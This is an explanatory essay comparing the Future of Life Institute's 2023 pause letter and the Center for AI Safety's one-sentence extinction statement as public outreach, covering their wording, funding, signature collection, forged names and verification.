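# The 2023 AI Pause Letter and the One-Sentence Extinction Statement Compared as Public Outreach

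## The two documents and who issued them

In spring 2023, two American nonprofits each published a text about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), signed by well-known people. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) issued the pause letter, dated 22 March 2023, which called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) released the extinction statement on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

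Both documents are open letters, published with their supporters' names. Signers of the pause letter asked named actors to take a specific action, while signers of the extinction statement endorsed a claim without committing themselves to any policy. Anyone who wants the public and governments to take a technical danger seriously faces a choice between requesting something specific, which loses the people who dislike the request, and agreeing publicly on very little, which leaves open what should follow.

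The web page of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) gives 22 March as the publication date, but most people first saw the letter about a week later. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-signed on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded, and newspapers carried the story that day. FLI had circulated the text under an embargo, an agreement not to publish a document before a set time, but copies reached social media before the embargo ended. About nine weeks passed between the day the public could read the letter and the release of the extinction statement.

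### AI in the spring of 2023

When the pause letter appeared, rival companies were hurrying to launch products similar to ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI, a San Francisco company, had released in November 2022. On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model (a system that learns from huge quantities of text how to produce more of it). In *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, a story of 31 March, Reuters described GPT-4 as able to hold a human-like conversation, compose songs and summarise long documents.

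In March 2023, a ceiling set at GPT-4 ruled out only systems that nobody had yet released and that very few companies could build. OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025, and the same ceiling would now rule out ordinary products. There was also no agreed measure of how powerful a model is. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using training compute, the total number of calculations that go into training a model.

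### The Future of Life Institute and its money

Five people founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in March 2014: the cosmologists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark, a researcher at Tufts University. Their stated aim was to steer powerful technologies towards benefiting life and away from large-scale risks. The institute has focused mainly on AI, but also works on biotechnology and nuclear weapons. It makes grants, holds conferences and lobbies governments. Tegmark was its president when the pause letter came out. He now chairs the board, and FLI's *Our people* page lists Aguirre as president and chief executive.

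FLI's staff wrote the pause letter. The institute says they consulted Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused nonprofits, and that the other signatories learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign. Tegmark told Reuters he had heard people say that Elon Musk, one of those signatories, was trying to slow down the competition. He called the idea "hilarious" and said Musk had no part in drafting the letter.

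Reuters first described FLI as "primarily funded by the Musk Foundation". It later corrected the story, describing the foundation as a major donor to FLI rather than the primary one, but the reprint at the news site Our Today still has the original wording.

The figures support the correction. *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (Alexander, 2022) reports, from the Musk Foundation's tax filing, that the foundation gave FLI $4 million in 2021. Musk was also an adviser to the institute. But in the same year Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave FLI cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million, more than 160 times the Musk Foundation's gift, according to *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, an entry on the watchdog site InfluenceWatch. The entry also cites FLI's own figure for its income in 2023, the year of the pause letter, which was $624,714, including $600,000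 from one person. Buterin's donation covered the rest of the institute's spending that year.

Musk's money mattered more shortly after the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded, when his $10 million donation paid for what FLI's *Finances* describes as the world's first academic grant programme in AI safety. The same page calls Buterin "our largest donor by far" and says he has no role in FLI's decisions. It also rules out donations from large technology companies and from any company trying to build human-level AI, including Musk's own. These are the institute's assurances about itself, and a ban on corporate money would not exclude a private foundation. Still, anyone who dismissed the pause letter in 2023 as a project that ran on Musk's money was wrong about its funding. Many readers probably met that claim uncorrected, so it is part of the letter's reception even though the accounts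 contradict it.

### The Center for AI Safety

CAIS is a San Francisco nonprofit, founded in 2022, with a narrower remit than FLI's. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives its mission as "reducing societal-scale risk from AI through research, field-building, and advocacy". Field-building means training people to work on AI safety. The Center for AI Safety's *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI* lists courses, fellowships and a computing cluster among the nonprofit's activities. Dan Hendrycks, who has a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley, was the director in 2023 and still is.

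The idea for the extinction statement came from outside CAIS, from David Krueger, then a professor at the University of Cambridge. He proposed a single sentence instead of a longer letter, hoping it would draw wider agreement. CAIS adopted the idea, collected the signatures and still hosts the statement's web page.

The people behind FLI's pause letter and CAIS's extinction statement broadly agreed about the danger. FLI's staff cited a paper by Hendrycks in the letter, and when other researchers complained to Reuters about being cited in it, he stood by the letter, saying it was sensible to consider events that seem unlikely but would be devastating. On FLI's side, Tegmark, Tallinn and Buterin all signed the extinction statement. The choice to issue a demand or a shared claim therefore owes more to decisions about outreach than to differences of belief.

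### Why researchers had kept quiet about extinction

The extinction statement was so mild that it could make news only because the people signing it had not been saying it already. Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee why he thought they had been silent. In 2012 he had come across deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, in online lectures by Geoffrey Hinton, and concluded that machines far more capable than people might arrive within a few decades. He went to Montreal to study under Bengio, hoping that the experts had good reasons not to worry, but said he found nobody really thinking about it. For most of his time in the field, he said, human extinction from AI was "a taboo topic", and researchers "feared for their careers" if they brought it up.

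That testimony contains two explanations. If researchers had never considered the question, a public statement could offer them little more than an argument or an example. If many were privately worried and afraid to say so, a list of respected names could make speaking up less risky. Krueger leans on the first explanation when he describes his early years. He told Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*, that nobody in the field "had good counterarguments" either. But he also told the committee that he had watched more and more researchers grow concerned over the following decade. Both explanations can hold if worry spread faster than people's willingness to admit it.

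Krueger's account calls for some caution. He was recalling events years afterwards, and he misdated ChatGPT's release to 2023 when speaking to the committee. He also started the statement and now campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI. Sources from the time do support him. In the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers wrote that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. According to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*, Hendrycks told the *New York Times* that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had until then expressed their worries only in private. But Hendrycks was also an organiser, and none of these sources gives the number of researchers who kept quiet or an example of a career that suffered.

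The silence was also far from complete. FLI had been raising the subject since 2014, and the pause letter's references include books and papers on AI as an existential threat by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Russell and others. As far as the evidence shows, the taboo applied to ordinary machine-learning researchers and executives raising the subject under their own names.

### What an open letter can do

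FLI thought its call for a pause might work because the leading laboratories would themselves have liked to pause but felt they could not stop while their competitors carried on. It expected a joint public commitment to relieve that pressure. Failing that, the letter was meant to "help channel the political will" for regulation that would take much longer than six months. A letter of this kind can therefore achieve some of what its organisers want even if the laboratories carry on training.

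An open letter can also show how many people agree, or which people. A large number of signatures is evidence that a worry is widespread, but not that it is respectable, which a short list of leading scientists can help show. Both kinds of evidence depend on the organisers checking that each signature came from the person named, which is harder for a long list that anyone can join than for a short one drawn up by invitation.

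CAIS had a subtler aim, which its preamble describes as creating "common knowledge" of how many experts take the severe risks seriously. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that this preamble is more than twice as long as the statement itself. In the technical sense, something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. Suppose that thirty people in a university department all think the risk is serious, but each believes they are nearly alone. A confidential note telling each of them the true number would correct that belief, but it wouldn't make anyone much more willing to speak up, because none of them could tell whether the others had received it. If a newspaper printed the thirty names on its front page, anyone who raised the subject at lunch could assume that the whole table had seen the list.

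Including a demand may make it harder to show how many researchers are worried. Those who share the worry but think a six-month pause is unworkable won't sign, so their colleagues will undercount the worried. They can still sign a statement that only makes a claim they share, but an official who reads the list of signatories will learn that there is a problem without learning what they want done.

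### Why the two are hard to compare

CAIS's organisers knew how the pause letter had gone when they issued the extinction statement, so the two documents were not independent tests of a demand and a shared claim. The Verge's *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against ‘risk of extinction’* (2023) recalled that some experts had thought the pause letter overstated the risk, while others accepted the risk but rejected the remedy. It reported that Hendrycks kept the extinction statement brief to avoid the same disagreements. A long list of proposed remedies, he said, "dilutes the message". Whatever the extinction statement achieved may be partly due to what its organisers learned from the pause letter.

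The audience had changed as well. The reporters who covered the extinction statement had covered the pause letter, and the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) began by observing that experts had come together "again". Between the two documents, on 16 May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had appeared before a Senate hearing on AI. A first warning may make people readier to listen to a second, or less interested because they have heard it before. Nobody can know how the extinction statement would have been received in March.

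The two documents also differed in several ways at once. The pause letter runs to several paragraphs with footnotes and covers dangers ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to the loss of control over civilisation, while the extinction statement has 22 words and covers one danger. A reader commenting under *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on an online forum, preferred the CAIS text because the organisers had concentrated on relevant public figures, which made the names quicker to verify and the list less overwhelming, and because the claim was simple enough for a broad coalition. Only the last of these reasons concerns the wording. The others concern the signatories, and either FLI or CAIS could have chosen to invite a short list of people or to let anyone sign.

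The signatories also gave journalists different stories to tell. In March, Musk's signature let reporters frame the letter as part of his rivalry with OpenAI. In May, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) could open with people warning against "the artificial intelligence technology they were building". That story is more arresting, but it also invites the suspicion of regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. The May statement made no demand, which made it easier for those executives to sign, so its design partly shaped the coverage. But their fame would have drawn reporters to almost any text.

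People who considered signing both documents offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Bill Gates did not sign the pause letter, doubting that asking one group to pause would solve the problem, but he signed the extinction statement two months later. His views on AI could have changed in between, so the differences between the documents may not fully explain his decisions.

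## What the texts said: a specific demand and a shared claim

FLI's pause letter states its demand in a single 23-word sentence at the top of the page, one word longer than the whole extinction statement. FLI could have collected signatures for that sentence alone, much as it did in 2025 with a short call to prohibit the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In 2023 it followed the demand with nearly 600 words of argument and proposals, so anyone who wanted to sign the demand had to sign the rest too.

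### FLI's argument for a pause

The signatories received a finished text, apart from the few people whom the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had consulted. It opens by warning that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could be deeply dangerous, both for society and for humankind as a whole. FLI cited twelve books and papers in support, some of which raise very different concerns. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, on machines that escape human control, appears in the same footnote as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues criticised ever-bigger language models for reasons such as bias and energy use. FLI also cited two news stories, one about Altman and one about Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory, to support the claim that leading laboratories acknowledge the risks.

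FLI then quoted its own 2017 guidelines, the Asilomar AI Principles, which call for planning for and managing advanced AI with care and resources that match its importance. It complained that nobody was doing so and that laboratories were instead in "an out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control.

Four questions come next, each beginning "Should we". They concern machines that flood the media with propaganda, the automation of every job, nonhuman minds that might eventually replace people, and the loss of control of civilisation. Hardly any reader would answer yes. Asking questions allowed FLI to raise the gravest outcomes without estimating their likelihood. It also meant that someone who signed out of concern about propaganda did not have to affirm that machines might one day replace humanity. The word "extinction" does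 not appear in the letter.

This mixture bothered some people who were otherwise sympathetic. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI open letter*, posted the text on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many members worry about AI. Tristan Williams commented there that the question about propaganda was important but seemed to lead away from threats to humanity's survival. Greg Colbourn replied that a moratorium needed the support of a global majority, whose members could have different reasons for backing it. A long list of dangers suits Colbourn's strategy but makes the warning less clear.

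FLI also said that powerful AI should be built only once people are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. This condition has no time limit, so a signer who took it literally was accepting a lasting burden of proof on developers, which goes far beyond a six-month stop. FLI then quoted OpenAI, which had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for leading projects to limit how fast their use of computing power grows. FLI answered, "We agree. That point is now." But FLI was about to ask for a halt, which OpenAI had not suggested in that passage.

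### The demand and the measures around it

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked "all AI labs" to pause immediately. In the next sentence, it asked for the pause to include "all key actors", a much smaller group. In its FAQ of 31 March, FLI explained that it meant the very few developers able to train such systems, and that other AI research and products already on the market could continue. Colbourn still pointed to the word "all", and to the plural "governments" further down, as a sign that the call should reach beyond the West.

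Six months was a minimum, and FLI did not specify what would end the pause. In the meantime, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". If the protocols took a year, a signer could read the letter as requiring laboratories to wait or as allowing them to resume sooner. FLI did not resolve this in its FAQ, where it described the demand as a pause "for 6 months" and dropped "at least".

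The safety standard is loose as well. Criminal courts use "beyond a reasonable doubt" for a very high degree of certainty. In a footnote, FLI claimed ample legal precedent for applying it to AI, and gave as its example the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. But those principles say that AI systems must not "pose unreasonable safety risk", which is a much weaker standard. Most people would agree that cars meet it, even though cars kill people every day. The principles are also not legally binding.

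FLI also wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", so that each company would announce that it had stopped and outsiders could check. The letter contains no method for checking. Somebody would have had to monitor the large data centres where companies train their biggest models, and in March 2023 hardly anyone outside the companies could have verified a pause. The demand therefore depended on the tracking of "large pools of computational capability", which FLI was asking in the same letter for governments and developers to set up.

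FLI called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. That turns a request to a few companies into a call for state power, which someone who liked the idea of voluntary restraint might well dislike. FLI did not specify which governments should act, under what law, or how long they should wait first.

The governance list has seven items: regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of powerful systems and computing power, watermarks and other ways to tell real material from synthetic, auditing and certification, legal liability for harm, public funding for technical safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. None of these depends on a pause, so a legislator could have supported all seven while opposing the pause, but could not sign the letter for the list alone.

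The letter ends hopefully, with a long "AI summer" in which people enjoy the systems they already have, and a reminder that society has paused other technologies. FLI's examples, in another footnote, are human cloning, changes to human genes that children inherit, gain-of-function research (experiments that give pathogens new abilities) and eugenics. Eugenics is a strange choice, since it was as much a political movement as a technology, and its opponents wanted more than a pause. The FAQ has a much closer precedent. In the 1970s, scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and a 1975 conference at Asilomar drew up rules for resuming them. This example would have suited the letter better, since FLI wanted AI laboratories to do roughly the same thing.

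### The missing definition of "more powerful than GPT-4"

To comply, a laboratory would have needed to know which training runs to stop. If "more powerful" referred to what a model can do, developers could not be sure in advance whether they were allowed to begin a run, because they learn what a model can do mostly by training it. Abilities are also uneven, so a new model might write better code than GPT-4 but worse poetry.

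In the FAQ's opening answer, FLI worded the demand differently, calling for a pause on models "larger than GPT-4". Researchers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Size is easy to state before training, but a smaller model trained on more text can outperform a larger one.

Further down the same page, FLI answered the objection that nobody knows what "more powerful than GPT-4" means by pointing to training compute. It wrote that most researchers agreed compute was "a good proxy" for a model's power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. Developers can estimate compute before a run starts, and outsiders can at least try to count the chips and electricity it takes. This was the best of the three readings, but FLI gave no figure. A rival laboratory couldn't look up GPT-4's figure either, because OpenAI had left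 it out of the technical report that FLI cites in the letter.

Another weakness of the clarification was that the signatories had signed the letter but not the FAQ, and FLI warned at the start of the FAQ that its answers did not necessarily reflect their views. An organiser can explain a vague phrase after collecting signatures, but cannot claim that the signers agreed to the explanation.

A compute ceiling also weakens as training methods improve. If researchers halve the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, a laboratory at the ceiling can train a model that would previously have needed twice the permitted amount. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. A fixed ceiling was probably good enough for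 a six-month pause, but regulators would have had to keep lowering it during a longer one.

The vague wording was useful for outreach because newspaper readers had heard of GPT-4, while a threshold in numbers of calculations would have meant nothing to most of them. But it also made the letter easy to criticize. According to Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, Altman objected that FLI had missed "technical nuance about where we need the pause".

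### The extinction statement, phrase by phrase

According to CAIS's sentence, "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" ought to be "a global priority". It places this risk "alongside other societal-scale risks such as" nuclear war and pandemics.

Mitigating a risk means making it smaller or less harmful, which almost any policy might do. An executive who believes careful companies should build advanced AI before careless ones do could sign, and so could a campaigner who believes nobody should build it. The phrase "the risk of extinction" also implies that a risk exists without giving its size, so people who put the chance at one in a thousand and people who put it at one in two could both agree that it needs reducing.

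"Extinction" is much harder to soften. Krueger told Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press that he was not "wedded to some particular kind of risk", but that extinction caused by AI systems that get out of control had historically been the most controversial one. CAIS therefore kept the most contentious word in the debate and cut nearly everything else. This makes sense if the organisers wanted to end a taboo, because a statement about "serious harms" would have left researchers as nervous about the word "extinction" as before. Yet the sentence doesn't mention loss of control, so it would also cover terrorists using AI to design a pathogen that killed everyone.

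The words "a global priority" assign no task to any company or government. They describe one of many priorities, not necessarily the top one. A signer agrees to little more than the view that officials should take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously.

The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war conveys the scale of the danger without a number. "Alongside" can mean that AI belongs on the same list as those two, or that it deserves the same rank. The Center for AI Safety chose the stronger meaning in its press release, whose headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". In the release, Hendrycks said that the world had cooperated to reduce the risks of nuclear war and that AI needed "the same level of effort". The comparison also suggests a remedy, since governments already have treaties, agencies and budgets for both dangers. But the two dangers suggest different remedies.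 Governments prepare for pandemics with disease surveillance and vaccines, and they try to prevent nuclear war through deterrence, arms control and strict controls on uranium and plutonium.

One signer, the security expert Bruce Schneier, focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and overlooked the word "extinction". Two days after the release, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had signed because he would put AI in the same bucket as pandemics and nuclear weapons, which he called "a really low bar". Even the one-sentence statement therefore makes at least three separate claims: that AI could cause human extinction, that reducing this risk should be a global priority, and that the risk belongs with pandemics and nuclear war. Schneier signed it although he rejected the first claim.

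### What CAIS left out

On the day of the release, DW noted that the sentence left out what the risks were, how severe they were, how to reduce them and who should do so. It also gives no timeline. Krueger, who initiated the statement, later gave the Canadian parliamentary committee details that he could have added. He estimated that superintelligent AI was about five years away if nobody intervened. He explained that developers could give a system slightly wrong goals, which it would then pursue using resources that people need to survive. As one simple remedy, he suggested getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. The heads of AI companies probably would not have signed a statement that included these details.

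Climate change is also missing from the list of comparable dangers, although CAIS counted climate scientists among the coalition in its press release. "Such as" leaves the list open, so signing did not mean denying that climate change belongs on it. Adding it would have brought in a partisan argument, which may justify the omission, but readers who see climate change as the obvious global emergency could feel slighted.

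CAIS's press release called dealing with the harms AI was already causing "crucial", and Hendrycks told O'Brien that nobody was claiming ChatGPT or GPT-4 posed a risk of extinction. Neither point is in the statement itself. Meyer criticised it for drawing attention to long-term risks and away from propaganda and bias, as many critics had said of the pause letter. Cutting the text to 22 words may even have strengthened that objection, because FLI's letter had included a question about propaganda.

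### Why CAIS stopped at one sentence

Hendrycks gave reporters several reasons for keeping to Krueger's idea of a single sentence. He told Roose that CAIS did not want to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". He told Fortune that a longer statement can lose its core message and that "people might object to small details".

A longer text can still make its core message clear to readers. FLI put its demand in one sentence at the top of its letter, so a hurried reader could find it at once. But a clear layout doesn't resolve potential signers' objections to small details, because they are agreeing to every paragraph. CAIS first showed its statement to a few well-known researchers, including Hinton. They could read it in a few seconds and had very little to edit.

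Hendrycks also hoped that the statement would inspire "additional thought on policies". But by leaving policy open, CAIS gave an advantage to signers who already had proposals and an audience. A week earlier, as Roose reported, Altman and two colleagues had called for an international AI safety organisation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Meyer suspected that executives liked the sentence because it contained no concrete action that could limit their options. His suspicion is compatible with Hendrycks's explanation, since a text that proposes no policy neither offends anyone's policy views nor threatens anyone's business.

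Brevity also helps create common knowledge, which the Center for AI Safety gave as an aim in its preamble. When a researcher signs a 600-word letter, her colleagues cannot tell which parts persuaded her. She may have signed because it called for watermarking. Signing a single sentence leaves less doubt about the signer's views, but it can still mislead people, as when Schneier publicly signed the statement even though he did not fear extinction.

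### What each extra assertion costs

Simple arithmetic supports Hendrycks's worry about details. Suppose that organisers approach 1,000 people, who sign only if they accept every assertion in the text. Suppose also that 90% of them accept each assertion, and that a person's view of one assertion does not predict their view of another. Then 900 people would sign a text with one assertion, and 810 (90% of 900) would sign a text with two. With *n* assertions, the share who sign is 0.9 to the power *n*.

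| Assertions in the text | People who sign, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 900 |
| 2 | 810 |
| 3 | 729 |
| 10 | 349 |
| 20 | 122 |

If 90% of candidates agree with each assertion, independently of the others, about 35% will agree with all ten assertions in a text, and about 73% will agree with all three in a shorter one. The extinction statement has three assertions. The pause letter has well over ten, including seven in its governance list. These percentages are shares of the people asked to sign, so they do not predict the total number of signatures. FLI let anyone sign and ended up with far more names than CAIS.

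Real opinions are not independent. Someone who fears losing control of AI will probably also approve of audits, liability and safety research, so several assertions may put off the same people. If the same 100 people reject all ten, the other 900 still sign, as many as would sign a single assertion. But if each of the ten puts off a different 100 people, nobody signs, which is worse than the result in the table. FLI ran some risk of this when it combined the spread of propaganda with the replacement of humanity, because people who care most about one of these often think the other is a distraction.

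Most people don't refuse to sign something over every disagreement. FLI acknowledged that not all its signatories agreed with it "a hundred percent", and accepted that. Under Stein-Perlman's post, a commenter with the initials JWS sympathised with several complaints about the details and still supported the letter on balance. A signer like this can overlook a request for watermarks that seems pointless, but may refuse to sign over a government moratorium that seems dangerous. The number of assertions then matters less than whether one of them is intolerable, and in FLI's letter that was most likely to be the pause itself. Cutting the governance list would not have won over people who objected to the pause.

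The arithmetic leaves out that an extra assertion can also attract signers. Colbourn had stayed up until the early hours drafting his own argument for a global moratorium, and he was delighted to wake up and find FLI's letter, much more than he would have been by a sentence without a demand.

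## How the signatures were collected, checked and displayed

FLI and CAIS both began by asking people privately. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a survey of the earliest signatories by two MIT students, reports that FLI approached hundreds of leading researchers and industry figures and had their signatures weeks before it published the pause letter. A few scientists saw CAIS's sentence first, and it then went to several of the big AI laboratories, where some employees signed, according to Roose. For everyone else, FLI put a form on its web page that anyone could fill in, and at first it published names before anybody had checked them. CAIS also had a form, but it published a name only after its team had confirmed the person's identity and judged them notable enough to include.

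### The leak and the false names

When the embargoed pause letter leaked, strangers found the form, and some signed other people's names. Gorrell reported in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that Altman and Gates both appeared at the top of the list before the embargo ended. Altman's name was more surprising because he seemed to be asking his own company to stop training its next model.

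Other forgers added the names of Xi Jinping, China's president, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, which cited the *Guardian*. LeCun said on Twitter that he did not support the letter. His fake signature gave a prominent opponent a good reason to attack the letter in its first week.

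Aguirre, then FLI's vice-president, told Gorrell that the Altman and Gates signatures were fake, and that FLI had removed them and "tightened our vetting process". Altman's name reappeared after the embargo ended, and the rapper Ja Rule appeared at the top of the list. On 29 March, *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* (Hendrix, 2023) reported an entry for "John Wick, The Continental, Massage therapist", which used the name of an assassin played by Keanu Reeves in a film series.

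In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) blamed the forged signatures on the early sharing of the letter, which let people add names maliciously before it was ready to publish. That explains the first forgeries, but the names Ja Rule and John Wick appeared after the letter was public, when FLI wanted strangers to use the form. The leak made the forgeries start earlier, but an unchecked form would have had them anyway. An organiser of an earlier online petition described a simple remedy at the time, which was to read every name before posting it. That petition's team had updated its list every hour or two and held back any name they doubted.

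FLI could delete a false name quickly, but restoring confidence in the others was harder. People working in AI told Gorrell that they were "shocked" by some of the names and "didn't trust any of it". Reporters had to confirm the real signatories one at a time. A Reuters journalist confirmed that Musk had signed, as had Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, which is known for its image generator. Tegmark vouched for the signatures of Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

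### How FLI checked names afterwards

FLI then stopped adding names to the public list but kept collecting them. In a notice above the list, it gave "high demand" as the reason and said its vetting needed to catch up. It also said it had individually verified the names near the top.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) now has two levels of checking. According to a note beside its list, it marks a signature as "verified" if it has been in direct contact with the person or has found a public declaration by them. For every name it publishes, verified or not, the signer must confirm an email address, software filters out spam and duplicates, and a member of FLI's vetting team reviews the entry.

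Confirming an email address proves only that somebody can open that mailbox. Anyone can create an account in the name of John Wick, so the reviewer has to catch false names. FLI therefore has a short, well-checked list on top of a long one that deserves less trust. This design is reasonable, and FLI would have avoided much embarrassment if the whole procedure had been running on the first day.

### Why the counts disagree

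Daily Nous reported in *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) that the pause letter had more than 1,100 names on the night of Tuesday 28 March 2023. Kahn (2023) gave the same figure the next morning in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. By the end of May, the trade publication CIO Dive was reporting more than 31,000. The Future of Life Institute rounded the total to 30,000 or more in its newsletter *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, and again on the first anniversary in Aguirre's retrospective, *The Pause Letter* (2024).

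| Date | Signatures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2023 | more than 1,100 | Daily Nous |
| 31 March 2023 | more than 1,800 | Reuters |
| 31 March 2023 | more than 30,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| By about mid-May 2023 | more than 50,000 | Struckman and Kupiec |
| Late May 2023 | more than 31,000 | CIO Dive |
| September 2023 | 30,000 or more | Future of Life Institute |
| March 2024 | more than 30,000 | Aguirre |
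| 23 February 2026 | 33,705 | Future of Life Institute |
| August 2026 | 31,810 | Future of Life Institute |

The two figures for 31 March 2023 are probably both right. Reuters could count the names on the public list, which FLI had temporarily stopped updating, while FLI could see everyone who had signed through the form. VICE's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* also gives more than 30,000. The date of FLI's figure is a little uncertain, because FLI's website also gives 31 March as the date of a later newsletter, *Don't Look Up!* (Jones, 2023), which mentions a policy brief that FLI did not publish until 12 April. If the earlier newsletter also went out after its stated date, the two figures conflict less.

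Struckman and Kupiec wrote that the letter had gathered 50,000 signatures in less than two months, yet CIO Dive reported a much lower number soon afterwards. The most likely explanation is that about 50,000 people filled in the form and about 31,000 of the entries passed FLI's checks. In that case, nearly four in ten entries were excluded. These would include pranks, but surely also some entries from genuine supporters who never opened the confirmation email.

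The total also fell by 1,895 between February and August 2026. FLI invites people to report signatures added in error, and it may have removed duplicates, but it gives no explanation for the drop on the letter's page. For most purposes, "about 30,000" is accurate enough. Whichever later total is used, the great majority of signers had joined by the end of May 2023.

### How CAIS recruited and verified its signers

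More than 350 people had signed the extinction statement by the day of its release. *AI poses 'risk of extinction' on par with nukes, tech leaders say*, in The Spokesman-Review, reported that 38 of them, about a tenth, were members of Google DeepMind. Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg had both signed, so researchers there had little reason to fear that signing would displease management. Their signatures are therefore weaker evidence than the same number from strangers who each decided independently.

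The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to its press release. CAIS told reporters that it had taken extra steps with the most prominent names, according to Business Insider's *AI poses 'extinction' risk comparable to nuclear war*. For everyone else, it had built a system before the launch that emailed the signer's work address, and it counted the signature only after the signer responded. A work address is much better evidence of identity than a private one, because a forger would need access to a university's or company's email system.

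At first, some signers missed the message, so CAIS made it more eye-catching and added a line to the form telling people to expect it. Its team could not confidently connect some entries' addresses to the people named, so someone had to check each of those entries by hand.

### The bar for having one's name published

All this took time, and the delay drew criticism. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where many researchers discuss AI risk, complained that CAIS seemed to have published no new signatures since at least a day before the announcement. He wrote that if he persuaded somebody well known to sign, that person would look for their name, fail to find it and feel annoyed. One person had already told him that the signatories were impressive but the organisation seemed untrustworthy. He thought this was the second such effort to fail at the basic task of accepting and verifying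 signatures, and he offered to find volunteers.

A helper replied on the organisers' behalf that a team was working around the clock and had already added names since the launch. The delay came partly from verification and partly from deciding who was notable enough, because CAIS believed the statement would have "greater authority (and coordination value)" if every name met a certain standard. The commenter accepted that checking takes work but said CAIS should have had more people ready for the first rush, since public attention would fade fast.

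His stronger objection concerned the purpose of the list. CAIS wanted to help people who had kept quiet about AI risk to speak up. He argued that for this, academics need to know who else at their own university has signed, and are unlikely to collaborate with Hinton or Hassabis. The criticism is fair. A worried doctoral student gains some courage from seeing Hinton's name, but would gain more from seeing the name of a lecturer in their own department. A list limited to famous people would have left that lecturer out. CAIS could have met the objection by printing a second, longer list below the first, roughly as FLI did.

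In practice, an academic post in any subject often seems to have been enough to get a name published. The Center for AI Safety's list had about 375 names on 31 May 2023, the day after the statement's release. Many belonged to assistant professors at universities that few newspaper readers would recognise. The signers also included people in fields far from AI, such as a professor of art, a professor of music and technology, a head of clinical haematology and an assistant professor of health and exercise science.

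CAIS labelled nearly everyone as "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". Only about 160 of the 375 signers, or 43%, are labelled AI scientists, though CAIS's headline was "Top AI Scientists Warn". Roose described the signers as executives, researchers and engineers working in AI, but far from all of them fit that description. The labels also do not measure influence over the technology. Altman and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, are listed as other notable figures, while Lex Fridman, best known for his podcast, is listed as an AI scientist because he had a research post at MIT.

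Still, the division let a sceptical reader ignore the haematologist and look only at the AI scientists, who included Hinton, Bengio, Russell, two of OpenAI's co-founders and several of Anthropic's. FLI's readers had to sort through a far longer list to do the same.

### Who was on each list

The lists differ most in how many leaders of the AI industry they contain. Nobody from OpenAI had signed the pause letter by 30 March, according to Fortune (2023). Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* noted that some DeepMind engineers had signed. So had the heads of a few smaller AI companies, such as Mostaque and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. But no executive from the major companies supported the letter, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023). Two months later, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the CAIS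 statement, along with Microsoft's chief scientific officer and chief technology officer.

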